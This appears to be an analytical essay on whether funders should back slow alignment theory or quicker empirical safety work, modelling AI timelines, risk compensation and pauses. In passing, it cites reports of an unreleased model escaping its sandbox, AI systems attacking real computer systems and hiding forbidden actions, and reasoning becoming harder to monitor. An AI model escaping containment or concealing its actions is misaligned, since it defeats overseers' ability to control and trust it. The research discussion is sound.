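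The race reduces the benefit, because a higher chance of alignment lowers the threshold in Tan's equation and players deploy sooner. Suppose the value of AGI starts out equal to the cost of deploying it and grows at 10 percent a year. With λ at 0.2, deployment comes after 4.8 years, with a 62 percent chance of alignment. If new theory doubles λ, deployment comes after 3.2 years, with a 72 percent chance. If deployment still came after 4.8 years, the chance would be 85 percent, so earlier deployment cancels more than half of the gain.

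### Losing more than the research budget

The option argument assumes that a funder can lose no more than the research budget. That assumption is doubtful for published research, because other people can act on a result in ways the funder would never have chosen.

A result could do harm by speeding up AI capabilities. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety research could advance the capabilities frontier for everyone, or help a rival catch up. Kosoy's agenda, for example, needs efficient learning algorithms, which would interest anyone building AI. If a result raised the yearly hazard rate of arrival from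 0.1 to 0.11, the chance of finishing in time would fall from 37 to 33 percent for every ten-year programme in the field.

A result can also make developers too confident. Economists call it risk compensation when people use a safer system more dangerously, as when drivers with seat belts drive faster. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI lab that chooses C, a measure of how capable its AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where S now stands for the amount of safety work others have done. The lab gets C + k if everyone survives and nothing otherwise, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k. The table shows the results when k is 10.

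| Safety work S | Capabilities the lab chooses | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% |

More safety work leads to more deaths here, even though the lab understands the risk perfectly. The outcome is worse if the lab misjudges the risk. If a flawed theorem convinces the lab that S is 40 when it is really 20, the lab chooses 30 and the chance of survival falls to 22 percent.

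Trammell does not think this is the usual outcome. In the model, extra capabilities are worth having however many the lab already has. In reality the benefits run out, and from then on safety work can no longer be offset. Aircraft, for example, became safe enough for mass travel, which raised the number of crashes, and then became much safer still. Compensation also takes time, and people are safer in the meantime. One reader added that compensation requires developers to be holding back out of fear, which they mostly are not. Trammell agreed that there is little restraint now but thought there could be more later.

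That reply is less reassuring than it sounds. A safety result cannot embolden a developer who will release a model regardless of the danger, but such a developer is also unlikely to pay much to use one. The developers who would adopt an expensive method are the cautious ones, whom a false assurance could mislead.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) makes a related argument about which problems to solve. Company leaders may delay deployment because of safety problems they can see are unsolved, but they overlook or do not understand others. Solving a visible problem removes a reason to delay while the hidden ones remain, so Dai thinks such work can have negative value. Dai would rather make hidden problems visible, and considers this almost as good as solving them.

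Much of alignment theory deals with problems that leaders are likely to overlook, such as what to align a model to, so by Dai's reasoning it should do little to hasten deployment. But Dai also doubts that developers would adopt a solution to a problem they do not recognise. This is awkward for funders of theory, because the work least likely to do harm would also be the least likely to be used.

Some of Dai's readers doubted that leaders delay even for visible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others might respond badly, and suggested working on the bad response instead.

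Finally, a wrong theory can misdirect other researchers. Suppose a funder pays three theorists for two years, and twenty other researchers then spend three years building on their mistaken definition of honesty. The field loses sixty researcher-years on top of the six the funder paid for. This harm can occur even if no developer is reckless, and it grows with the theorists' reputation.

### What a small chance of harm does to the value

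Suppose the project worth +0.8 also has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of size 10. Its value becomes

0.8 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.2.

A harm of this size is half as large as the benefit of a result that developers need, but the project is not worth doing if the probability of harm is above 8 percent. Possible harm also weakens the case for research with highly variable results, because that case depends on people being able to choose not to use the bad ones.

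Researchers could respond by publishing selectively. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful results, at the price of withholding 20 percent of the useful ones. The project is then worth

0.8 × 1.8 − 1 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.24.

If they withhold 40 percent of the useful results, it is worth −0.12. So the reviewers have to be good at telling the two apart, and secrecy makes that harder because fewer people can find mistakes. Sharing a result with only one developer creates another problem, because in Tan's model a player who believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. With D at 200, a lead of 10 percentage points in the chance of alignment is enough to make it deploy at once, whatever the prize is worth. A result that makes all AI systems safer is better shared with every developer.

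Another reply, probably true so far, is that theory speeds up capabilities less than empirical work does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an empirical method that trains models on people's judgements, made AI more reliable. Trammell suggests this may have made labs comfortable releasing more capable models. Resolution's founders, by contrast, could not name a theory non-profit that had affected frontier deep learning. One of Dai's readers argued that the fear of advancing capabilities has held back alignment ideas more than it has slowed AI. Another thought the opposite, and admitted that the question would be hard to study without bias.

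But a record of having no effect is weak evidence about the cases that give the option its value. A theory good enough to change how developers build AI could also change what they can build and how safe they feel deploying it. A funder should therefore estimate the chance of harm given that the research succeeds. In the illustration, research succeeds half the time, so if only successful research causes harm, a 10 percent overall chance of harm means a 20 percent chance given success.

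Whether a result does harm also depends on what kind of result it is. Trammell advises safety researchers to favour work that improves the safety of systems developers would deploy anyway over work that makes it acceptable to deploy more powerful ones. Theory aimed at superintelligence is mostly the second kind, so it is especially prone to risk compensation if developers ever start to hold back. Theory that exposes danger would instead give a cautious developer a reason to wait, for example if ARC's methods showed that a model was more likely to cause a catastrophe than its tests suggested, or if a proof showed that a popular safeguard could not work.

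## How a pause or slower AI development changes the value of theory

A funder can do little to shorten a long line of research, but governments and AI companies can change how much time it has. In option terms, a pause or a slowdown postpones the expiry date.

At a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, a one-year pause that starts now raises the chance that 3-year research is ready in time from 55 to 67 percent. For 20-year research, it raises the chance only from 1.8 to 2.2 percent. Both chances grow by a factor of about 1.22, but the 20-year research gains much less because its chance was so small to begin with.

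The kind of slowdown matters as well as its length. The slowdowns in the last two columns below both raise the average wait from five years to ten.

| Time the research takes | No slowdown | One-year pause | Five-year pause | Hazard rate halved for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 55% | 67% | 100% | 74% |
| 10 years | 14% | 17% | 37% | 37% |
| 20 years | 1.8% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 13.5% |

Fast research benefits more from a guaranteed pause than from a lasting slowdown, because it needs only a few guaranteed years. The reverse is true for slow research, because a lasting slowdown leaves a larger chance that AI arrives very late.

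These figures depend on how much work remains rather than on the programme's total length, so a 20-year programme with three years to go gains as much from a pause as a three-year programme that starts today.

### What research makes of the time

The calculation above assumes that every extra year brings a year's progress. Li Gan, an economist, treats the rate of progress as the main unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the monthly hazard of catastrophe is

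(hazard of running the current model + hazard of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S).

Raising S by about 0.69 halves every later hazard. During a pause, the company avoids the hazard of advancing, but it still runs a model that might escape its control.

Gan imagines a regulator who promises that the hazard will never exceed about 5 percent a month and that no capability will arrive more than a year late, since a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. The regulator must make both promises before learning how much protection a month of safety research provides.

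In Gan's scenario, the company can keep both promises under one plan. It uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year. By the end of that year, its supply has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

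That 8 percent assumes that the productivity of safety research is 69 percent of Gan's central value, the lowest level at which this plan works. At the central value, the risk is 2 percent. Below 57 percent of the central value, no plan can keep both promises. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm, because the company spends more months running each dangerous model. In that case, fixed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

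Gan's central estimate is that each month of research at the usual scale removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this value, so Gan derives it from two judgments by the AI Futures Project. The project judges that full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a regime of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut this to about 40 percent. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how much hazard each month of research must remove to produce that drop.

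Gan built into the model the assumption that a year's pause would help a great deal, so the model cannot serve as evidence for it. If the second judgment had been 70 percent instead of 40, the monthly reduction would be about 1.3 percent under the same equations, and meeting the ceiling would take at least six years instead of 17 months. The starting risk is also in dispute. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10 percent, and stresses that the scenario's numbers are not estimates.

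### Using the time early or late

For a short pause, Gan calculates the net reduction in cumulative hazard per month as

m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. At the start of the 18 months, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, so the first month of a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. After about month 16 the value is negative. By then the current model is dangerous to run, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

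Even in the case that favours waiting, the advantage is small. When the productivity of safety research triples over the period and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9. Starting then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting at once.

Slowing capabilities research has a similar trade-off. It gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but prolongs exposure to the models already in use. In the paper on dividing computing power, Gan finds that the benefit of more time outweighs the harm from longer exposure unless the productivity of safety research is below about 16 percent of its central value.

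High productivity can also make extra time less valuable. In the paper on racing companies, Gan defines the value of a month as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. As safety research becomes more productive, this value rises and then falls, because very productive research soon leaves little hazard to remove. Something similar is true of a single line of theory. If ARC were certain to finish next month, or to need 20 more years, a one-year pause would make little difference to its work.

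The papers on risk ceilings and on dividing computing power both support early safety research under their central assumptions, but "early" means early in the final 18 months. Even Gan's earliest pause comes late for theory that takes ten years.

### Computing power and people

Safety research in Gan's model depends largely on computing power, while most alignment theorists need little of it. The model partly accounts for this, because half of ordinary safety learning requires no dedicated computing power. The other half has diminishing returns, so using 20 times as much computing power makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

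A pause helps human theorists mostly by giving them another year to work, since the chips it leaves idle don't add to the number of theorists. The first month of an early pause would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.255 if a company moved all its research computing into safety, but by 0.057 if only the learning that needs no computing power continued.

A more serious mismatch is that each addition to the stock of knowledge in Gan's model gives immediate protection, whereas an unfinished theory may give none. Suppose a company pauses for a year to wait for a theory that turns out to need two years. If the company gains no new protection and computing power doesn't grow during the pause, waiting raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 percent. If the theory had needed only six months, the same pause might have removed most of the danger. Anyone who wants to pause for a theory therefore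 needs to know how close it is to completion, which theorists can seldom say.

Computing power will matter more to theory once AI systems do much of the work, though mainly for the proofs.

### Moving quickly, then pausing briefly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for a short pause late in development. He points out that life without superintelligence is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill them. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

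Waiting could still be better, because safety research would lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50 percent.

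| Yearly fall in risk from research | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

As in Gan's model, time is worth most when research makes moderate progress.

Bostrom then lets the rate of progress vary. He expects moderate progress before AGI exists, while researchers can develop theories and study weaker systems. Once they can examine the real system, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress and several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate. He expects a long, slow period of fundamental alignment research after that. He therefore recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years.

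This schedule is close to the worst possible one for slow theory, because theorists would have less time before AGI and the pause would end before the fundamental research had got far. But the schedule depends on premises that a funder of alignment theory may not share.

One is the restriction to people alive today, which Bostrom adopts only for this paper. Suppose instead that the only downside of waiting is a 0.1 percent chance each year (an invented figure) that some other disaster ends humanity's future. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from 9 years to 38. Most of the slow theory considered so far would be finished in that time.

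Another premise is that a company can hold a finished AGI fairly safely while researchers study it. In Gan's model, a pause at that stage does more harm than good because the AGI is already dangerous. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to contain it. This gives Gan some support, since a company may fail to contain a model it has not deployed.

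Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, chips and algorithms might improve during the pause and cause an explosive advance when it ended. In Gan's model, however, catching up quickly can reduce risk. A year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company then spends less time at the most dangerous levels. The model assumes that a step forward is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly, which seems optimistic.

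### What a late pause does for theory begun early

A short, late pause would be too brief to develop a slow theory from scratch, but it could be long enough to finish one already under way. In the earlier example of a 20-year programme, people needed 6.7 years to choose the definitions while AI did everything else, which gave them a 26 percent chance of finishing in time at a hazard rate of 0.2. A two-year pause on arrival would raise that chance to 39 percent if the theorists start now. If they wait until the pause begins, they will still need nearly five more years when it ends.

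The prospect of a late pause is a stronger reason to fund the early, human part of a theory today than to fund the proofs, which AI could do during the pause. A funder should also allow for the chance that no pause happens, since the companies that would have to agree to it are racing one another.

Developers would need some of the pause to retrain the actual system and test the theory on it. Theory could also make the pause more useful. In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another 20 percent, and riskier systems fail the tests more often. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to launch, without fixing a date in advance. However, the tests he assumes usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour much more precisely than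 tests can, and such an estimate would be most valuable when developers were deciding whether to end a pause.

### The slowdowns of 2026

The pauses so far have been much shorter than these models assume. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI paused again in September and expects to need more pauses, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both delaying some releases but neither was stopping.

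Even if these pauses delayed advanced AI by a month, the chance that research that takes 3 years is ready would rise only from 54.9 to 55.8 percent. For research that takes 20 years, the gain would be about 0.03 percentage points. OpenAI paused mainly to secure its systems, and such a pause can interrupt safety research too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to safer environments, although the company gave priority to safety and alignment work. The pause would not have interrupted theorists who work without large models.

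Some proposals would allow more time for safety research. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that slower progress could give researchers another year or two. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the existential risk from each company to, for example, 1 percent a month. It estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

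Companies bound by a common rule could slow down much further. In Gan's racing model, the pace that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the 18 months to 69, giving theorists an extra four years. But Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, sets no limit on speed. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

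An international agreement could last longer still. In a scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, while safety research continues. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier more and more quickly. The agreement would hold only while the other country still had time to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that most proposed limits are meant to end eventually. It also warns that a cap on computing power alone would not stop progress, because algorithms and data would keep improving.

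One response is to restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on research likely to advance frontier capabilities. A long ban might give slow theoretical work enough time, but it could also outlaw some of that work. For instance, Kosoy's search for efficient learning algorithms might count as capabilities research, so the agreement would need an exemption that inspectors could apply.

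## A worked comparison of theory with safety work that pays off sooner

The money and people that go into alignment theory could instead go into empirical safety work, which usually brings smaller gains sooner. This illustration compares the two for a single funder, and all its inputs are invented.

The theory project takes 15 years and has a 20 percent chance of success. A successful result is worth 50 on average, including cases in which developers turn out not to need it and so don't pay to adopt it. The project's expected value is 0.2 × 50 = 10 if theorists finish before advanced AI arrives. If AI arrives first, the unfinished work keeps a fraction f of that value, because AI researchers may be able to continue it. The empirical project takes one year and is worth 3 on average if researchers finish it in time, and nothing otherwise. The comparison omits discounting, and it omits cost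 because both projects cost the same.

Suppose the date of arrival follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 years and a spread of 1. The chance that each project is ready in time is then

theory: Φ(ln 5 − ln 15) = 13.6%

empirical work: Φ(ln 5 − ln 1) = 94.6%.

The theory project is worth 10 × (0.136 + 0.864f), or 1.36 + 8.64f, and the empirical project is worth 3 × 0.946 = 2.84. Theory is the better choice if f is greater than (2.84 − 1.36)/8.64, which is about 0.17.

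| Median arrival | Theory ready | Empirical work ready | Value of theory | Value of empirical work | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 50% | 99.7% | 5.00 + 5.00f | 2.99 | None needed |
| 5 years | 13.6% | 94.6% | 1.36 + 8.64f | 2.84 | 0.17 |
| 2 years | 2.2% | 75.6% | 0.22 + 9.78f | 2.27 | 0.21 |

If the median is more than about 9 years away, theory is the better choice even when unfinished work is worthless. As the median gets shorter, the break-even f rises to a peak of 0.22 at about 2.7 years. At still shorter medians it falls, because the empirical project also starts to miss the deadline. A funder who puts f above 0.22 would therefore choose theory at any median.

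Because the value of theory rises linearly with f, a funder who is unsure about f needs only its average. A 20 percent chance that AI researchers would recover the full value of unfinished work, and an 80 percent chance that they would recover none, gives an average of 0.2. That is enough to favor theory if the median timeline is 5 years, but not quite enough if it is 2. Charbel-Raphaël's figure of 0.1 would be too low in both cases.

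These thresholds favor theory too much in one respect, because they assume f is the same however early AI arrives. If the retained value instead grows in proportion to the work done, it would have to reach 0.50 just before completion for theory to break even at a median of 5 years. At a median of 2 years, theory would lose even if the retained value reached 1. If the retained value builds up over the first four years, while theorists settle the definitions, and then stays level, the thresholds are lower, at 0.22 for the 5-year median and 0.38 for the 2-year median.

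### Which input decides the ranking

The next table changes one input at a time from a baseline with a median of 5 years, a spread of 1 and an f of 0.1. At that baseline, theory is worth 0.61 less than empirical work. A positive number means theory is worth more.

| Input changed | Low value | Theory's lead | High value | Theory's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory's chance of success | 5% | −2.28 | 40% | +1.61 |
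| Median arrival | 2 years | −1.07 | 15 years | +2.51 |
| Retained fraction f | 0 | −1.48 | 0.3 | +1.11 |
| Spread of the timeline | 0.5 | −1.87 | 1.5 | +0.51 |

Any of the four can reverse the ranking, but theory's chance of success has the largest effect. At a median of 5 years, halving that chance to 10 percent raises the break-even f from 0.17 to 0.50, and doubling it to 40 percent lowers the break-even to 0.01. Doubling the value of the empirical project has the same effect as halving theory's chance of success, because only the ratio between the two payoffs matters.

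The median matters a great deal between 5 and 15 years and much less between 2 and 5. For a funder who already expects AI within five years, the choice depends mostly on whether f times the payoff of theory exceeds the payoff of empirical work, and more forecasting would not help much.

Real forecasts give a similar picture. On Ord's timeline from March 2026, 15-year research begun that month has about a 45 percent chance of being ready in time, so theory wins even at f = 0. An essay on the blog Multiplier, drawing on the views of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, roughly estimates a 25 percent chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031. Counted from mid-2026, these figures imply a median of 4.7 years and a spread of about 1.1, and theory then needs an f of 0.15. If Christiano's 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year applied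 every year, theory would need an f of 0.20. At these payoffs, theory therefore wins under all three forecasts if f is above 0.20, but under only some of them if f is lower.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that the empirical project's result never becomes obsolete. If the result instead becomes useless ten years after it is produced, the break-even f falls to 0.10 at a median of 5 years but only to 0.20 at a median of 2. At a median of 15 years, the empirical project loses nearly two-thirds of its value.

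The comparison also assumes that the funder can spend the whole empirical budget at once. If the money instead becomes available in 15 equal yearly instalments, the alternative to theory is a series of small one-year projects, each worth a fifteenth as much, and many of them would also come too late. At a median of 5 years the series is worth only 1.21, so theory is worth more at f = 0. At a median of 2 years the break-even f is 0.03. Theory therefore compares badly with empirical work that a funder could pay for today, but much better with work that somebody would do in 2035.

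### Why nobody has measured the inputs

No programme in alignment theory has yet produced a method that protects an advanced AI system, so there is no record from which to calculate a success rate or an average duration. MIRI's abandoned programme is a single case, and its own leaders were unsure why it failed. Expert opinion doesn't settle the chance of success either. When Irving debated Yudkowsky at a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, or anything close to them, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). Irving signalled strong disagreement. Funders who based their estimate of success on Yudkowsky's view would reach the opposite conclusion from those who relied on Irving's.

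The payoffs are just as hard to observe. Researchers can measure how much an empirical method improves a model's benchmark score, but the 3 in the illustration stands for a reduction in the risk from much more powerful systems that nobody has built. Even after such systems arrived, people would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it would have been without the research.

Arrival will also happen only once, and forecasters could never tell from a single date whether a spread of 1 had been more accurate than 1.5. They can test their methods on earlier milestones, as several have. Of the main inputs, only f can be tested directly, by giving AI agents half-finished research to continue. Even that experiment would measure only what today's agents can do with a project whose ending people already know.

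Given this uncertainty, the calculation can show a funder which beliefs would have to be true for theory to be the better choice, but not whether they are true. For example, a funder might find that the answer depends on whether the chance of success is above 15 percent, and would then know to focus the debate on that estimate.

### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

The comparison so far assumes that a success is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, challenges the argument that work aimed at early arrival does more good because fewer people are working on the problem and the risk of a takeover is higher. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline is correct, regardless of how likely that timeline is. It compares three scenarios, in which AI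 research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

For work against AI takeover, the note calculates impact as

reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover.

Arguments about timelines usually consider only the first term. To estimate the second, two of the contributors, Mia and Will, each multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough people with good values hold power, and that society then avoids serious mistakes in examining and combining its values.

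| AI research fully automated by the end of | Value of the future without takeover, Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

A value of 1 would mean that humanity is certain to reach a nearly best possible future. Will's figures are much lower than Mia's, mainly because he thinks it less likely that people with good enough values will hold power. Both put the value of the future about 30 to 50 percent higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, where power is more likely to become extremely concentrated. Both also put it lower in 2045, mostly because China is more likely to lead by then. (Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which makes the 2035 future about 75 percent more valuable than the 2045 one. The note gives 93 percent.)

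Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that condition. It doubts that funders do, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well when there is no time to train people or build organisations. Longer timelines also let resources grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years. A slower transition might let funders pay for large numbers of AIs to do research while people can still control them.

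The contributors had little confidence in the numbers. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look most valuable on short timelines. Their main point was that people should include the value of the future at all.

The advice to funders is less encouraging for a 15-year theory programme than it first appears. A programme begun at the end of 2026 would still be unfinished nine years later, at the end of 2035, when Forethought thinks funders have the most leverage. Its value in that scenario would depend on f, which should be higher than in the 2027 scenario because AI researchers would have nine years of human work to build on and probably more time to continue it. The programme would be complete only in the 2045 scenario, where many other people would have worked on alignment too.

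Multiplier reaches the opposite conclusion, starting instead from when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which may be years before or after AI reaches a given level of ability. It takes a rough division of importance between four periods, which Greenblatt endorsed, and multiplies each share by how much a person's work would achieve in that period. The factor is 3 for the years before 2029 and a third for the years after 2036. The essay then scales the results to add up to 100 percent.

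| Period | Share of decision importance | After adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

On this view, finished theory from a 15-year programme would matter in less than 13 percent of the weighted total. The essay adds that research aimed at long timelines is less valuable because many other people will be working on the problem by then, and because the researchers have to guess what a distant situation will be like. The guesswork is less of a problem for a master's degree, the essay's main example, because its holder can adapt, and it may be less of a problem for general theory too.

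The result depends almost entirely on the factors of 3 and a third. If they were 1.5 and two-thirds, the period before 2029 would have 24 percent of the weight and the period after 2036 would have 28 percent. The essay's author says the factors could be completely wrong, because they came from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

One reader made a similar objection to Ord's essay on LessWrong, agreeing that timelines should be broad but arguing that most people should still focus on short ones. In a footnote, the reader narrowed this to most of the available labour, weighted by quality, which leaves room for some people to do slow work.

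Much of the disagreement is about who should act on the argument. A skilled researcher who can run a useful experiment this month gives up a lot by starting a 15-year programme, while a mathematician who knows little about current models may give up very little. A donor may also give up very little by funding such a programme if empirical groups cannot yet use the money.

### Funding both

If each extra dollar brought the same benefit as the last, the funder in the illustration should spend the whole budget on whichever project ranked higher. In practice, the best people and ideas in each field get money first, so returns diminish. Suppose the benefit rises with the square root of spending. Let A be the value of theory with the whole budget, B the value of empirical work with the whole budget, and x the share that goes to theory. The total benefit is

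A√x + B√(1 − x),

and it is highest when

x = A² / (A² + B²).

With f at 0.1, the best share for theory is 22 percent at a median of 2 years, 38 percent at 5 years and 77 percent at 15 years. At a median of 5 years the split brings 27 percent more benefit than spending everything on empirical work, even though theory ranks lower. (This assumes that a theory programme can still work on 38 percent of its budget, which may be untrue of a group with only two members.)

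Splitting the money also reduces how much benefit a funder loses when the inputs are wrong. Suppose a funder gives theory 38 percent because they believe f is 0.1, but it is zero. They lose only about 2 percent of the benefit they could have had. If they are right about f but the correct median is 15 years, they lose 8 percent, compared with 52 percent if they had spent everything on empirical work.

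Projects that pay off under different timelines also hedge one another. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and one working solution is enough. Take two independent projects that can succeed only if AI arrives early, each with a 40 percent chance in that case. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 32 percent. Replacing one of them with a project that has a 40 percent chance only if AI arrives late raises this to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 40 percent. The mixed pair does better because a second success in the same scenario adds nothing, so its advantage holds even for a risk-neutral funder.

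The hedge is weaker than this if the two projects depend on the same idea. For example, a theory of debate and an experiment on debate could both fail, whatever the timeline, because judges cannot follow the arguments.

Ord applies the argument to the whole field and thinks timeline uncertainty matters even more for the shared portfolio than for any one person's choice. An individual donor therefore needs to know what everyone else is funding. If the best share for theory is 38 percent and the field gives it 10 percent, the next dollar does more than twice as much good in theory as in empirical work. But if the field already gives theory 60 percent, the next dollar should go to experiments. In the July interview with Wiblin, Ord also warned that broad uncertainty does not justify picking whichever timeline suits you. He wanted governments to prepare for early AI while also building technical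 approaches that may need many years.

Resolution offers a different reason to combine projects. Its launch post describes a collection of theoretical and empirical bets that could all fail, but any of which would increase confidence in alignment if it succeeded. Resolution also expects partial successes to fill each other's gaps. For example, learning theory might identify when and how developers should intervene in training, while debate and similar methods might identify what behaviour to aim for. Projects like these are worth more together than apart, which is not necessary for a hedge. Resolution argues that they should also share a building, because groups that exchange ideas only every six months would have few chances to do so if superintelligence arrives in a few years.

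### How organisations choose now

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, announced that it now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously aimed to understand the networks fully by breaking them into parts that people could interpret. That agenda was experimental rather than theoretical, but it was similarly slow to alignment theory.

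Most of the reasons Lindsey (2026) gives in *Interpretability team priorities update* concern the rising value of quick results. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were computing when they did so. In the illustration, raising the value of the empirical project from 3 to 4.5 would have a comparable effect, lifting the break-even f at a median of 5 years from 0.17 to 0.34. Anthropic's team has kept some basic science, including research on how models generalise.

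A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind. The company's interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well, chosen according to what the team does best. The fact that two leading teams made the same move is some evidence about the value of slow interpretability research. It is weaker evidence about theory, because both teams work inside companies with immediate safety problems and access to the newest models. Theorists have neither, so they would gain less by switching.

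Funders have continued to include theory, usually alongside a larger range of other work. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety in its *TAIS RFP* (2025). It marked its favourite areas and set a higher standard for some others. Its guide for applicants included theoretical approaches to alignment. The grants database Granted AI lists estimating rare misbehaviour, which is close to ARC's work, among the theoretical topics. It also lists the programme as supporting research on large language models or research whose insights could transfer to them. That condition would presumably have been harder to meet for an agenda as far from current systems as Kosoy's.

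Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution is a much larger commitment to theory. Resolution says the process took only six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and that the base grant includes a small budget for funding other groups. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described the organisation, then called Sequent, as having "a portfolio of under-resourced research bets".

The grant is partly a bet that theory can be finished in less than 15 years. Resolution is investing heavily in automated research and gives the next two to three years as its example of a short timeline. In the illustration, at f = 0, theory is the better choice if researchers can finish it within 8.9 years when the median timeline is 5 years, or within 4.2 years when the median is 2. If automation cut the work to three years, theory would clearly be the better choice in both cases, but Resolution is not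 confident that automation will work in time.

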